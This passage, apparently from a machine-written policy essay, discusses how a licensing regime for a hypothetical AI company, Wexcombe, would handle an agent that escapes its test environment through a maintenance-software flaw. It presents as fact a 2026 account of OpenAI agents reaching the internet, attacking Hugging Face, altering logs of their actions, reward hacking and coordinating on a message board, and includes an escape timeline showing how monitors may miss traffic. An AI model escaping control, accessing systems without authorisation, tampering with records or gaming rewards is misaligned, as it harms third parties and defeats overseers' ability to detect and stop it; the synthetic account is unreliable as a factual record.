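The clauses also give the shift staff a lot of power over the company, since 16 of them could halt most of its work with agents by resigning together. Wexcombe can protect itself by training and examining another 32 engineers who normally do other jobs. But people borrowed from a product team may be slower to stop a run that their colleagues depend on.

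None of this deals with why people left. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his complaint as being about the company's culture, not a missing rule. A management requirement can at least bring such complaints to the regulator early. Wexcombe should have to let departing staff talk to the regulator in private, whatever confidentiality agreements they have signed. It should also have to explain in writing who will take over each person's work.

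### An agent gets out

Suppose Wexcombe meets every capacity condition. Its posts are filled, everybody on duty has passed the exam, and that night's escape test found nothing. An agent then finds a previously unknown flaw in the landlord's remote-maintenance software and uses it to reach the internet.

| Time | What happens | Rule that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The agent makes its first outside connection | None |
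| 22:20 | The monitor raises an alert about unfamiliar traffic | Capacity: working monitoring equipment |
| 22:35 | A trained person opens the alert, but the traffic looks like routine maintenance | Capacity: staff on duty |
| 23:05 | The person still can't rule out an escape and stops the run | Management: a duty to stop when in doubt |
| Next day | Wexcombe reports the escape and checks every similar run | Management: reporting and repair |
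| Later | Wexcombe compensates anyone the agent harmed and pays a penalty | Outcome: liability and a ban on unauthorised access |

The entry for 23:05 is the most important, and having enough staff doesn't guarantee it. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. According to The Next Web, another alert came on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. So people were available and, as far as anyone knows, free to stop the test, but they had no rule for what to do when they weren't sure. After the agents got into Hugging Face in July, they did much of the damage within 13 hours, so stopping Wexcombe's agent after 65 minutes could make a large difference.

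If the monitor misses the escape, the people on duty won't know to respond. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's own alert came three days later. The agents had also tried to alter the records of their actions. Wexcombe's one-way log would preserve those records for investigators, but it wouldn't alert the people on duty.

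Better management rules could make an escape less likely. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. Wexcombe should have to read a sample of the runs that earned high rewards and remove the reward from any agent that cheated. OpenAI's agents also misbehaved most when they had plenty of time to work on problems that might have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. A limit on how long an agent may spend on an unsolved problem would be easy to impose, but the staffing and facilities conditions don't require one.

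An outcome rule would punish Wexcombe for the escape however well it had prepared, which gives the company a reason to look for flaws that no inspector has thought of. The rule needs exact wording so that violations are hard to dispute. OpenAI's framework, for example, set a "critical" threshold for hacking ability that refers to flaws "of all severity levels". In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), one expert said that the July models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but that there was room for dispute. For Wexcombe, a violation could be any connection from a test environment to an outside address, which investigators can establish from the landlord's network records.

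The rule also has to cover models that nobody outside the company can use. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model most responsible for the July attack was internal. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have counted loss of control as a critical safety incident. But it counted a model's deception of its developer only "outside a designed evaluation", as Rep. Trahan's office explained in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A developer could argue that this excludes an agent that deceived its testers during a test. Wexcombe's licence makes no exception for tests and applies to each model from the first day of training.
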